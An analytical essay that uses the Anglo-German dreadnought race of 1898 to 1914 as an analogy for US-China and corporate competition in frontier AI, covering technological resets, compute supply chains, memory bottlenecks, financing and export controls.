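# The dreadnought race as an analogy for competition in advanced AI

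## The naval race of 1898 to 1914 and today's AI rivalry

The Anglo-German naval race was a competition to build battleships that lasted from Germany's first Navy Law in 1898 to the outbreak of the First World War in 1914. Germany, a land power with a young fleet, set out to build a navy that Britain could not ignore. Britain, which already had the world's largest navy, built more ships than Germany did. Some writers on artificial intelligence treat the race as a guide to today's competition to develop the most capable AI systems, which involves the United States, China and a handful of companies.

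In both rivalries, an established leader faces a determined challenger over a technology that is expensive and improves fast. Whether the similarity goes deeper depends on what caused the naval race, and historians still disagree about some of its causes.

### From the first Navy Law to the war

In 1898 and 1900 the German parliament passed two laws that committed the country to a large battle fleet. Their architect was Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Naval Office. Tirpitz did not aim at equality with the Royal Navy. 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), an encyclopedia article by the historian Dirk Bönker, gives the planned ratio as two German capital ships to three British. (A capital ship is a navy's largest fighting ship. In this period that meant a battleship or a battlecruiser, a faster ship with similar guns and thinner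 armour.)

Tirpitz wanted the fleet mainly for diplomatic leverage. He reasoned that a fleet two thirds the size of Britain's would have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea. Even if Britain won, it could lose enough ships to endanger its standing everywhere else. He expected Britain to avoid that risk by bargaining with Germany and accepting it as an equal among the world empires. Bellin (2023), in *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy*, quotes Tirpitz's definition of this "risk theory", which called for a fleet so strong that war, even for the greatest sea power, would "imperil his own position in the world".

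For years Germany's naval programme put little pressure on Britain. British planners noticed it early, but until well after 1906 they worried more about France and Russia. Japan destroyed most of the Russian fleet in the war of 1904 to 1905, and between 1904 and 1907 Britain settled its main quarrels with France and Russia, leaving Germany as its main naval rival.

The Royal Navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought in 1906, in the middle of the naval race. Earlier battleships carried a mixture of heavy and medium guns. The new ship had a main battery of heavy guns of a single size, and its turbines made it faster than its predecessors. O'Connor (2023) points out in *The Dreadnought After Next* that the advantage came from combining existing technologies in a new way. "Dreadnought" became the name for every battleship of this type. Older battleships, including Britain's own, became "pre-dreadnoughts"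 and counted for much less in any comparison of fleets.

Germany followed with a Navy Law in 1906 that fitted the new type into its existing programme at three large ships a year. Another law in 1908 raised the rate to four a year for the next four years. After that, the two countries were openly racing. In 1909, suspicions that Germany was secretly building ahead of its published timetable caused a scare across Britain. The British government responded with a huge building programme and raised new taxes in the People's Budget, although this led to a constitutional crisis. Germany could not raise money in the same way. German critics of the navy, some of them inside the government, pointed out that Britain was richer and argued that the army should come first.

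In February 1912 the British war secretary, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to explore an agreement, but the talks failed. By then the result of the race was hardly in doubt, and Bönker concludes in 1914-1918-online that Britain had won almost as soon as it began. The pace slowed as Germany's period of building four ships a year ended and it shifted money back to the army. When war came in August 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers built or under construction, and Germany had 26.

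Specialists do not all accept the weight that this standard account puts on Germany. Historians who study the German side still describe a serious challenge and a real race. Many historians of the Royal Navy now think the German fleet mattered less to British policy than older books claimed, because Britain went on planning to defend a worldwide empire against any rival. *Are Sino-US relations really comparable to the WWI-era Anglo-German rivalry*, on the LSE's blog, argues that analysts who compare China with imperial Germany tend to rely on the historian Paul Kennedy, and through him on Arthur Marder, whose main books on the pre-war navy came out in 1940 and 1961. Analysts who draw lessons from the dreadnought race may therefore be relying on a version of events that some historians have abandoned. The risk is greatest for lessons about why Britain built what it built, while the German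 laws and building rates are much better established.

### The AI rivalry in December 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly released models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, which are some months behind the American frontier. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

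It is hard to say how many months behind Chinese labs are. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, wrote on 30 June 2026 that they tend to trail by "just months", at a fraction of the cost, but gave no figure. A numerical estimate exists for one model, Anthropic's Mythos, which the company announced in the spring of 2026 and which is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. According to the historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Anthropic expected open-source models and foreign programmes to match Mythos within six to eighteen months. This forecast spans a wide range and comes from a company with a stake in the answer, so it would be unwise to read it as a measurement of the gap between the two countries. Anthropic has also urged American policymakers to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, but that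 range reads as an ambition and is little evidence of the current lead.

The main physical input is compute, the computing power from specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models. It is very expensive. Kuehn and Chawla, in *Behind the Billions*, put worldwide capital spending on data centres at $455 billion in 2024. For 2026, Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Alphabet $195 to $205 billion, Microsoft $175 billion and Meta $130 to $145 billion. These plans total $720 to $745 billion, but they cover everything the companies build, and only part of the money goes to AI.

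Compute is also where China is weakest, and Ferguson attributes its lag mainly to chips. China cannot get the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the Dutch company ASML makes, and without them it cannot produce the most advanced chips in quantity at a reasonable cost. The United States has reinforced this weakness with export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to named countries. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the policy under President Biden partly to a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of work as well as people can) would gain irreversible dominance. But China generates more electricity than the United States, builds data centres faster, and has a near monopoly on gallium and germanium, two elements that chipmakers need.

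Two races are going on at once, one between the two governments and the other between companies. Ferguson puts the number of serious corporate competitors at around five, perhaps only two and at most a dozen. The White House wrote in March 2026 of a national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance", but private firms own the models and most of the data centres. Nothing quite like this existed in 1909, when private yards built many of the dreadnoughts but built them for navies, with money voted by parliaments.

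Governments that believe they are in an AI race can do much to bring one about by acting on that belief. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a narrative that has taken hold in the United States that the race is already under way. It also warns that the prospect of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could set off an intense security dilemma, in which one state's steps to make itself safer make another less safe.

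### How to test an analogy

An argument from analogy uses a case that has run its course to draw a conclusion about one that has not. It starts by matching the parts of the two cases, such as which country corresponds to Britain and what corresponds to the fleet and the shipyards. This is easy, since almost any two rivalries can be matched with some ingenuity. It is harder to find what caused the outcome in the first case, which has to be done before asking whether the same cause is at work in the second. Many resemblances turn out to be irrelevant to that cause. For example, Edwardian Britain and the United States are both English-speaking countries with large navies, but neither fact explains why dreadnoughts cost what they did.

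In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) defines an arms race as a situation in which going fast benefits whoever does it. If speed is bad even for the fastest, the situation has a different structure, however fast everyone is going. People in AI are clearly moving fast and say they are racing, but this behaviour doesn't establish that they face the incentives of an arms race. Grace compares inferring a race from it to watching chess champions play aggressively and concluding that they must be in a tournament.

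Bellin argues that Germany's fleet won no concessions from Britain but encouraged Britain to settle its disputes with France and Russia. He thinks China's naval build-up is pushing its neighbours together in a similar way. Bellin does not extend this argument to AI, but if it holds there, a rapid Chinese push towards the frontier will bind the United States more closely to its allies.

China corresponds well enough to Germany, and America's allies to France and Russia. But much of Britain's reconciliation with France and Russia came before the alarm over the German fleet that supposedly produced it. Britain came to terms with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, while according to 1914-1918-online, German building became a primary concern of British naval policy only after the laws of 1906 and 1908. The German fleet more plausibly caused something narrower, the coordination of the British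 and French fleets that began in 1912. The threat was concentrated across the North Sea, and a partner that could guard other waters freed British ships to meet it.

AI offers a partial parallel. The Netherlands has ASML, and Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, so some of America's partners have technology that America cannot easily replace. But a cheap Chinese model does not threaten a third country the way a battle fleet does. The country may simply start using it, and Drexel reports that Chinese open-source models are already gaining users abroad. The naval case therefore gives some reason to expect the few countries that control the chip supply to side with Washington, but no particular reason to expect others to do so.

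### Who has used the comparison

Few people have compared the naval race with today's AI rivalry in any detail. The clearest example is *AI Race*, an essay by Prasad and Welch that the newsletter ChinaTalk published in 2023. They treat the naval race as an "indefinite race", one with no finish line, and argue from it that the United States must stay ahead of China at every moment. Their history is loose. They give Germany four dreadnoughts to Britain's two by 1908, although the first German dreadnought did not enter service until 1909. In a note that weakens the essay's example, the editor writes that the navies racing before 1914 had put too little into submarines, and that war did not bear out the terms on which they had been competing. If that is right, staying ahead on the measure everyone is watching may bring less advantage than the essay assumes.

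The comparison has also been attributed to Ferguson, but the evidence is too weak to confirm that he made it. Smart AI Trends' *No Treaty, No Ceiling* (2026), an unsigned post on an investment blog, paraphrases a column of his in The Free Press as drawing a parallel between AI and the Anglo-German race, in which each side presented its own building as defensive. The paper that Ferguson published at the Hoover Institution a day earlier, on 2 June 2026, does not mention the naval race. It compares the AI companies to the five families of *The Godfather*, fighting over a new market that no regulator controls, and the American lead to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

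Writers on AI rivalry usually compare it to the nuclear arms race. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, names the nuclear arms race and the space race as the precedents for Sino-American competition in AI. A forum post, *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, calls these two races the clearest examples of rivals reacting to each other. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania in which a central dispute is whether advanced AI could undo the mutual vulnerability that nuclear weapons created. James Fearon, a contributor, thinks it could not.

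Others object to weapons analogies of any kind. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, likened AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which are used in many other technologies. His naval example is the aircraft carrier, which Britain invented but the American and Japanese navies learned to use better. The National Institute for Public Policy, another American think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the academic literature, reports broad agreement among scholars that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, for much the same reason, though they accept that an arms race in military uses of AI could take place within it. The objection to weapons analogies is a strong one, and it applies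 to any comparison with battleships.

Writers who discuss the naval race today tend to have actual navies in mind, as Bellin does. During the Cold War, according to 1914-1918-online, it served as an object lesson in how arms races work, but it lost that role when the Cold War ended. It rarely comes up in the AI debate, so most of the specific parallels one could draw have no published defenders or critics. Yet it illustrates a kind of competition that the nuclear precedent does not. The United States began the atomic age with a four-year monopoly, whereas Britain had a long lead in battleships over rivals who could also build them. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which put much of that lead in question.

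## How a new design can erase a leader's lead

A technological reset happens when a new design makes existing stock obsolete and so reduces the lead of whoever held most of it. Britain reduced its own lead this way by building HMS Dreadnought, and historians still disagree about whether that was a mistake.

### What HMS Dreadnought changed

Around 1900 a typical battleship carried four 12-inch guns in two turrets and batteries of smaller guns. Gunners corrected their aim by watching where their shells fell, but they struggled to tell the splashes apart when guns of several sizes fired at once. HMS Dreadnought carried ten 12-inch guns and no medium-calibre guns. It could fire eight of its 12-inch guns to one side, twice as many heavy guns as its contemporaries (*Dreadnought, HMS*, 1914-1918-online, 2016).

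The engines mattered about as much as the guns. Older battleships had piston steam engines that gave 15 to 18 knots, needed long overhauls in port and risked breaking down if run at full speed for long. Dreadnought was the first battleship with steam turbines and could hold almost 21 knots. The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship* treats the turbines as the real break with the past. The American battleship South Carolina also had heavy guns of a single size, but it kept piston engines and was well suited to leading a squadron of older ships, which Dreadnought could join only by giving up its speed advantage.

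Portsmouth dockyard also built the ship fast. Britain launched it in February 1906 and commissioned it that December. In *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, Angus Ross, a retired Royal Navy commander who teaches at the US Naval War College, says construction took just over a year, when two years was normal. The yard saved time by using guns and turrets already finished for other ships. Ross gives the official price as £1,680,000, only about 12% more than the cost of one of the Lord Nelson class, the last British pre-dreadnoughts. Sir William White, a former head of British warship design, thought this price was too low because he suspected that the Admiralty had ordered many parts under earlier budgets.

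For a little more than an older battleship cost, a navy could buy a ship with twice the heavy broadside and at least three knots more speed. The older ship could neither outshoot nor outrun it. Once every major navy was ordering the new type, the older battleships, of which Britain had the most, were of little use in the main line of battle.

### The dispute over Fisher's decision

Admiral Sir John Fisher, the First Sea Lord and professional head of the Royal Navy, had pushed through the building of HMS Dreadnought. Critics at the time accused him of throwing away Britain's advantage in pre-dreadnoughts, and some historians have agreed.

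He had also abandoned a policy that suited Britain well. In *Four Lessons That the U.S. Navy Must Learn from the Dreadnought Revolution* (2010), Ross describes how the late Victorian navy deliberately kept its designs conservative and built them in batches. If a rival produced a good design, British yards could copy it and get their version to sea first. Britain had the most ships and the fastest yards, so it had little to gain from novelty and it made sense to let others take the risks.

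Fisher's defenders reply that someone would have built the new type anyway. The Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti published a plan for an all-big-gun ship in 1903, and an American naval officer proposed one with twelve 11-inch guns in the same year. The Admiralty knew of American, Italian and Japanese plans. If another navy had built one first, Britain would have lost the value of its old fleet without gaining a head start in building the new type.

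The historian John Brooks rejects this defence in *Dreadnought: Blunder, or Stroke of Genius?* (2007). He finds that in early 1905 Britain's position was strong and improving, and that only the United States was working towards an all-big-gun battleship, which was small and progressing rather slowly. Germany would not consider more than four 11-inch guns until it had news of Dreadnought. Brooks grants Fisher some successes but judges the policy unnecessary, risky, poorly thought through and based on inaccurate intelligence.

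The American timetable supports him. The US Navy laid down its first two ships of the type in December 1906 and did not complete them until early 1910. A British yard that started on the same day and took the normal two years would have finished about a year ahead. Waiting might also have erased less of Britain's lead, because the American ships lacked turbines and could still work with older battleships. But nobody at the Admiralty in 1905 could be sure how slowly the Americans would build.

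Ross objects that Brooks hardly mentions the battlecruiser, the ship Fisher really wanted. On Ross's account, Fisher thought torpedoes were making the battleship obsolete and hoped to replace it with battlecruisers and submarines, partly to save money. Dreadnought was a step toward that, meant to prove the turbines and the uniform guns. The plan went wrong because Portsmouth finished the battleship about two years before the first battlecruiser was ready for trials. The Admiralty had to order something in the meantime, and Dreadnought was the only proven new design.

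This explains why Fisher built a ship he did not much believe in, but it does not answer Brooks's argument. Fisher also chose the battlecruiser, which depended on turbines and big guns too. Ross accepts that Britain was far enough ahead of its rivals that it could, in theory, have stopped building battleships for a while. The obstacle was political. When the government dropped a single battleship from the 1906 programme, there was an outcry in Parliament.

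Another defence of Fisher is that the new type hurt Germany more. German designers had to start again, and Germany laid down its first dreadnoughts only in the summer of 1907. The larger ships also needed bigger docks and a wider Kiel Canal, the short cut between the Baltic and the North Sea. Work on the canal lasted until the summer of 1914. Germany had to meet these costs with a smaller naval budget. Yet Tirpitz at first saw Dreadnought as a "golden opportunity" to draw level, since both navies were starting from "point zero". Ferreiro's *Review of The Dreadnought and the Edwardian Age* credits this finding to the German naval historian Michael Epkenhans, and adds that Tirpitz came to regret taking the opportunity as Britain outspent and outbuilt him.

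Britain kept its lead in the new type. By March 1909 it had Dreadnought and three battlecruisers in service, before Germany had commissioned a single dreadnought. When war broke out, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 17, according to 1914-1918-online. But this outcome does not prove that the decision was sound. Britain could take the risk because it could replace its fleet faster than Germany could build one.

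### Stock and flow

The critics counted the ships Britain had, while Fisher's defenders count the ships it could build. An invented example shows how much the two counts can differ. The leading navy has 40 ships and builds 4 a year, while its challenger has 20 and builds 3. Then a new design makes all 60 ships worthless.

| Years after the new design | Fleets if old ships keep their value | Ratio | Fleets after a full reset | Ratio |
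|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 to 20 | 2.00 | 0 to 0 | none |
| 5 | 60 to 35 | 1.71 | 20 to 15 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 80 to 50 | 1.60 | 40 to 30 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 120 to 80 | 1.50 | 80 to 60 | 1.33 |

Five years after a full reset, the leader has 20 ships to its rival's 15, so the ratio has fallen from 2 to 1.33. The reset wiped out both sides' existing stock, but the leader still builds four ships for every three its rival builds, and the ratio will stay at 1.33 as long as those rates hold.

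The ratio of the leader's fleet to its rival's would fall towards 1.33 even if the old ships kept all their value, because the original 40 and 20 would make up less and less of the total. The reset brings that decline forward by decades. The loss is more serious when measured in ships, because the leader began 20 ahead and, at a net gain of one a year, needs 20 years to regain that margin.

So a reset hurts a leader only to the extent that its lead in existing ships is bigger than its lead in building rate. If the leader had been building 6 ships a year to the challenger's 3, it would have had twice as many ships both before and after the reset. If it had been building 3 to the challenger's 4, it would have fallen behind within a year of the reset, whereas with the old fleets intact the challenger would have needed 20 years to catch up.

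Real resets are usually gentler than this. If the old ships keep half their value, the leader has the equivalent of 40 ships to the challenger's 25 after five years, a ratio of 1.6. If the leader introduces the new design itself and builds for two years before the challenger starts, it has 28 ships to 15 after the challenger's first five years, a ratio of 1.87. Fisher's haste gave Britain a head start of this kind. In August 1914 Britain led by 1.7 to 1, with or without the ships still under construction, compared with the 1.5 to 1 Tirpitz had planned on.

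### Resets in AI

None of these historians was writing about AI, and the fleet has no obvious counterpart there. The closest match for the stock of existing ships is the set of models a developer has already trained. The flow of new ships corresponds most closely to the developer's capacity to train better models, which depends on compute, researchers and money.

AI models lose their value very quickly even without a dramatic invention. In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), David Roodman of the research group Epoch AI measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman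 and Bye, 2026) reports that less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna, also from OpenAI, matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. In this example OpenAI devalued its own earlier model, much as Fisher had devalued Britain's existing battleships.

If a fleet lost most of its value every year, the relative strength of two navies would always be close to the relative capacity of their shipyards, and a sudden new design would have little accumulated lead to destroy. AI is roughly in this position, because a frontier developer's lead already comes mostly from how fast it can develop new models, rather than from the models it has. The dreadnought panic is therefore a poor guide to what a new training method would do.

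The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 are the obvious historical test. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024. It had used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to make the model work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that worked in a similar way and came close to o1 on mathematics and coding tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time these models arrived on three of its four measures. The exception was a coding test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools.

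R1 showed how fast a follower could copy a new method, but the older models kept much of their value because developers make a reasoning model by training an existing one further. DeepSeek, for example, built R1 on its own V3. Navies could not turn pre-dreadnoughts into dreadnoughts by refitting them. The new method also made no lasting change to who led, and nearly two years later American companies are still ahead.

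Fast following limits the value of a lead. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. If a company stops improving its models, its customers will soon be able to get the same performance almost free. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok says people exaggerate this threat, because the frontier developers' own models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. He is right about customers who want the best model, but those who need only last year's performance have less reason to care who is ahead.

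### Do new methods favour whoever has most compute?

The clearest sign in 2026 of a new method, or of several at once, comes from OpenAI. In November its chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The measure is log-perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen. The evaluation group METR then analysed the figures for 13 models, tested on code from OpenAI's own software, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

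*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a fairly ordinary explanation for OpenAI's quick gains. It argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Once OpenAI fixed the problem, it could apply two years of saved-up research at once, using computing capacity that had grown in the meantime. This is a guess from public information, though it fits the timing. If it is correct, the improved methods produced gains so quickly because OpenAI already had the compute to exploit them, and a smaller developer with the same ideas would have gained less.

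The jump did not leave OpenAI's rivals far behind either. In September its GPT-6 Astra topped Epoch's overall index of model capabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that the model did not lead on software engineering. By mid-November newer models from the same two companies held the top two places. This may be partly because pretraining is only one source of progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own curve in reply to OpenAI's and stressed that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training.

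That second stage gives followers another way to advance. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, by Ivanov, compared open-weight reasoning models built on pretrained models that predicted text equally well. Their capabilities still rose over time, at about 52% of the pace of the best open-weight models, with a range of 35% to 75%. So a developer that cannot match the leaders' pretraining can still make considerable progress, although Ivanov doubts that the 52% figure carries over neatly to closed models.

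There is a more general reason to expect new methods for pretraining itself to help the biggest developers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that most past improvements in pretraining algorithms probably depended on scale, saving a larger share of the compute in large training runs than in small ones. If this continues, each new method will widen the gap between developers with huge data centres and those with modest ones, even if both learn of it on the same day.

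Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has just 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Better software can make up for such a shortage, but only with time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, an online essay revised in February 2026, collects three estimates that the compute needed for a given performance falls roughly three- or fourfold a year. At threefold, a developer with 7% of the leader's compute would need about two years and five months to reach the leader's current level, and at fourfold a little under two years.

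Chinese developers are closer than that. One possible reason is that comparing two sites exaggerates the gap, since no developer puts its whole capacity into a single training run and China has other data centres. Followers also learn from the leaders' products and publications, so they have less to discover for themselves. A lead in compute therefore seems to keep a developer ahead for less time than a simple calculation would predict. But unlike a lead in finished models, it carries over when methods change.

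### When the inputs change

A more serious reset would change what a country needs to build. *National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes the general argument. It rejects the idea of a broad race won by whoever adopts AI first and most widely, because major innovations also change the value of what countries already have. Some innovations create new elements of power, as railways did when they made access to steel important. Others change how much existing elements matter, or what states find worth pursuing. Before industrialisation, for instance, conquering land was one of the main ways to get richer, but afterwards raising productivity often worked better.

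In AI, they expected compute to become a new element of power, productive scientists and engineers to matter more, and population to matter less, since machines would take over some of the work of soldiers and clerks. They also thought medium-sized powers might sometimes adapt faster than large ones, because an organisation gains little from new technology unless it can reorganise around it.

Judged this way, HMS Dreadnought was a fairly modest innovation. It made the old ships less valuable, but building the new ones still took shipyards, steel, heavy guns and a great deal of tax revenue, and Britain had plenty of each. If the new type had depended on some material that Germany had and Britain lacked, Britain would have lost its advantage in building ships as well as its lead in old ones. In the numerical example, the leader might then have built 3 ships a year to its rival's 4, instead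 of 4 to 3.

The equivalent in AI would be a method that made advanced chips much less important, or one that left training limited mainly by electricity, where China has the advantage. Ordinary efficiency gains do not have this effect, because while they let a poorer developer do more with its chips, the richest developers can use the same savings to train larger models.

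## Shipyards and chip supply as the basis of a lasting lead

Britain recovered from the reset of 1906 because its industry could build dreadnoughts faster than Germany's. Both countries had enough steel and shipyards. Output depended more on a few complicated parts, each made by two or three firms at most, and on how much tax people would pay for the ships.

### What held up a dreadnought

Shipyards built hulls on slips, the sloping berths from which they launched ships. Many slips used for older battleships were too small for a ship of Dreadnought's size, but Germany still had enough large ones. In 1906 the British naval attaché in Berlin named six German yards that could each build an 18,000-ton battleship at the same time.

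The heavy guns and their mountings were a bigger problem. A mounting is the machinery that carries the guns, turns them towards the target and lifts shells up to them. HMS Dreadnought had five, with two guns in each. The historian Matthew Seligmann writes in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* that mountings took longer to finish than the hull that would carry them. Portsmouth saved time on Dreadnought by using mountings meant for the two ships of the Lord Nelson class. This delayed those ships, which were not complete until 1908, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval guns.

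Very few firms could make the mountings for heavy guns. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the British navy, told Parliament that the Admiralty had so far bought its 12-inch mountings from two companies, Vickers and Armstrong's Elswick works (Hansard, 1909). A third, the Coventry Ordnance Works, had the plant to make them but was still waiting for a trial order. In Germany, Krupp supplied most of the heavy guns and, in a combine with the Dillinger works, almost all the armour plate. The German navy could not turn to another armour supplier, so it could not make the combine deliver on time. Late armour held up the whole ship, and the Imperial Naval Office caused further delays with hasty design changes and late inspections.

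In May 1908 the Admiralty estimated that Britain could build at most six dreadnoughts a year, each delivered two years after the order. German yards took 36 to 40 months, so Britain could start a ship a year after Germany did and finish it at about the same time. Slow building also tied up German capacity. Germany needed 12 or 13 ships under construction to deliver four a year, while Britain could deliver six a year with 12 under construction. The Admiralty greatly overestimated the speed of the German yards because it saw Krupp's works at Essen growing.

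Britain ordered only two dreadnoughts in 1908, when Germany's budget provided for four. Its 1909 programme came to eight, two more than the Admiralty's own maximum of the year before. This was possible partly because Britain had already arranged to expand the production of gun mountings, which was the bottleneck. Officials approached one of the two mountings firms in November 1908, and by February 1909 both had agreed to extend their plant. Hansard records that McKenna told the Commons in May that the extension would be enough for the four extra ships.

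The Admiralty also spread the orders out. At the end of July, according to Hansard, it had ordered mountings for only two of the eight ships. By 8 September it had ordered them for five, including one set from Coventry. McKenna explained, also in Hansard, that he would order the rest only when necessary to finish the ships on time. So Britain could order eight ships in one programme without having to build eight sets of mountings at once.

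Britain's shipbuilding capacity lasted. According to *The Battleship Builders* (2022), Britain built fifty dreadnought-type ships in little over a decade, almost exactly twice as many as Germany.

### Taxes, debt and the German army

At Dreadnought's official price of £1.68 million, eight ships would have cost £13.4 million, or 60% of Britain's entire naval budget for 1898. In *The Race with No Finish Line*, Skold (2023) found that British naval estimates, the sums the government asked Parliament to vote, rose from £22.3 million in 1898 to £51.6 million in 1914. The army's estimates rose much less. From 1905, the navy's share of each year's increase in defence spending averaged over 100%, because the government was cutting army spending to make room.

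Britain paid for this mostly out of taxes. Its national debt fell from a peak of £771 million in 1903, just after the Boer War, to £661 million in 1914. Germany borrowed, and its debt doubled between 1898 and 1914, from £113 million to £225 million.

Germany does not seem to have run out of money, since its debt in 1914 was only 10.2% of gross national product, while Britain's was 27.7%. Dividing each debt by its percentage gives a national product of about £2.4 billion for Britain and £2.2 billion for Germany. If these figures are roughly right, the two economies were nearly the same size, and Britain outbuilt Germany because it spent a much larger share of its income on ships. Britain spent an average of 1.75% of its national product on the Royal Navy from 1903 to 1913. Skold's averages for 1899 to 1913 imply that Germany spent about 0.7% on its navy.

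Much of the difference went to the German army. In 1913 Germany had 791,000 peacetime soldiers, whereas the British regular army had 181,000. German defence spending rose from 2.8% of national product in 1912 to 3.69% in 1913, and the navy received less than 2% of that year's increase. Skold concludes that most of the extra defence money over the whole race went to the army, although in his figures the navy's share of each year's increase averaged almost three quarters. Both can be true because the average counts small and large increases equally, and the largest increase, at the end of the race, went to the army.

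Germany could have taxed more heavily, but the Reichstag resisted. The government relied on indirect taxes that fell hardest on ordinary workers, and when these reached their political limit it tried to tax inheritances. The landed nobility, who preferred the army to the fleet, defeated the attempt. Skold thinks Germany could have spent considerably more on the race. I see no reason in his figures to doubt this, but the money would have had to come from landowners or from the army, which faced both France and Russia.

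Skold also suggests that without the fleet, Germany could have had the extra divisions it needed to win in France in 1914. The Churchill Archives Centre, however, finds little evidence that the fleet deprived the army of resources in the short term. Either way, Britain's lead in ships was secure as long as Germany needed a large army and Britain did not.

### The AI supply chain

Making an AI chip involves more companies than making a gun turret did, and most stages have only a few capable suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, while Google and Amazon design their own. The designers rely on another company to make the chips, usually Taiwan's TSMC, which prints the circuits with ASML's lithography machines. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. Samsung and Micron are among the few companies that make it. Packaging then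 joins the processor and memory into a single unit, and a data centre supplies the electricity.

Memory now limits the production of AI chips much as gun mountings limited the production of battleships. In January 2026 the American government began to allow case-by-case sales to China of the H200, an Nvidia chip one generation behind the best. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that if the supply of memory is fixed, every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Portsmouth made the same trade when it used the Lord Nelsons' mountings for the Dreadnought, although in that case all the ships were British.

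The memory shortage is much worse for China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives similar figures of 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027, using assumptions about Huawei's output that it considers very generous. Each Huawei chip is also less powerful than Nvidia's best. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith put Nvidia's best chips at five to eight times as powerful as the best Chinese ones.

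China's advantage in electricity makes up for only part of this. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip that serves as the standard unit, and its computing equipment draws 170 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that by early 2028 its electrical power will double to 351 megawatts, while its computing power will grow by only about 74%. A country with plenty of electricity can run inefficient chips, provided it can make enough of them.

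The Americans also have a financial advantage, and it is wider than the one Edwardian Britain had over Germany. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Beijing can subsidise its companies, and has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, but this spending has not ended the shortage of memory.

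### How much compute each country has

On 14 May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued that the United States should tighten its export controls, and cited an estimate that doing so would give America roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it competes with Chinese developers and accuses them of copying American models by harvesting the models' answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* (2026) notes that the paper appeared during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls.

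Other estimates vary widely, mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI used customs records to trace where chips have gone since 2022, and found that 72% of the computing power is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts by ownership instead, and gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI gives five American companies 71%. The Institute for Progress considered only chips made in 2026, under different export policies.

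| Estimate | What it compares | American compute per unit of Chinese compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Total access, after tighter controls | about 11 |
| Epoch AI | Chips by location, since 2022 | about 7 |
| Epoch AI | Chips owned by five American companies and by all Chinese companies, end of 2025 | about 14 |
| Institute for Progress | Chips made in 2026, with no exports or smuggling | 21 to 49 |
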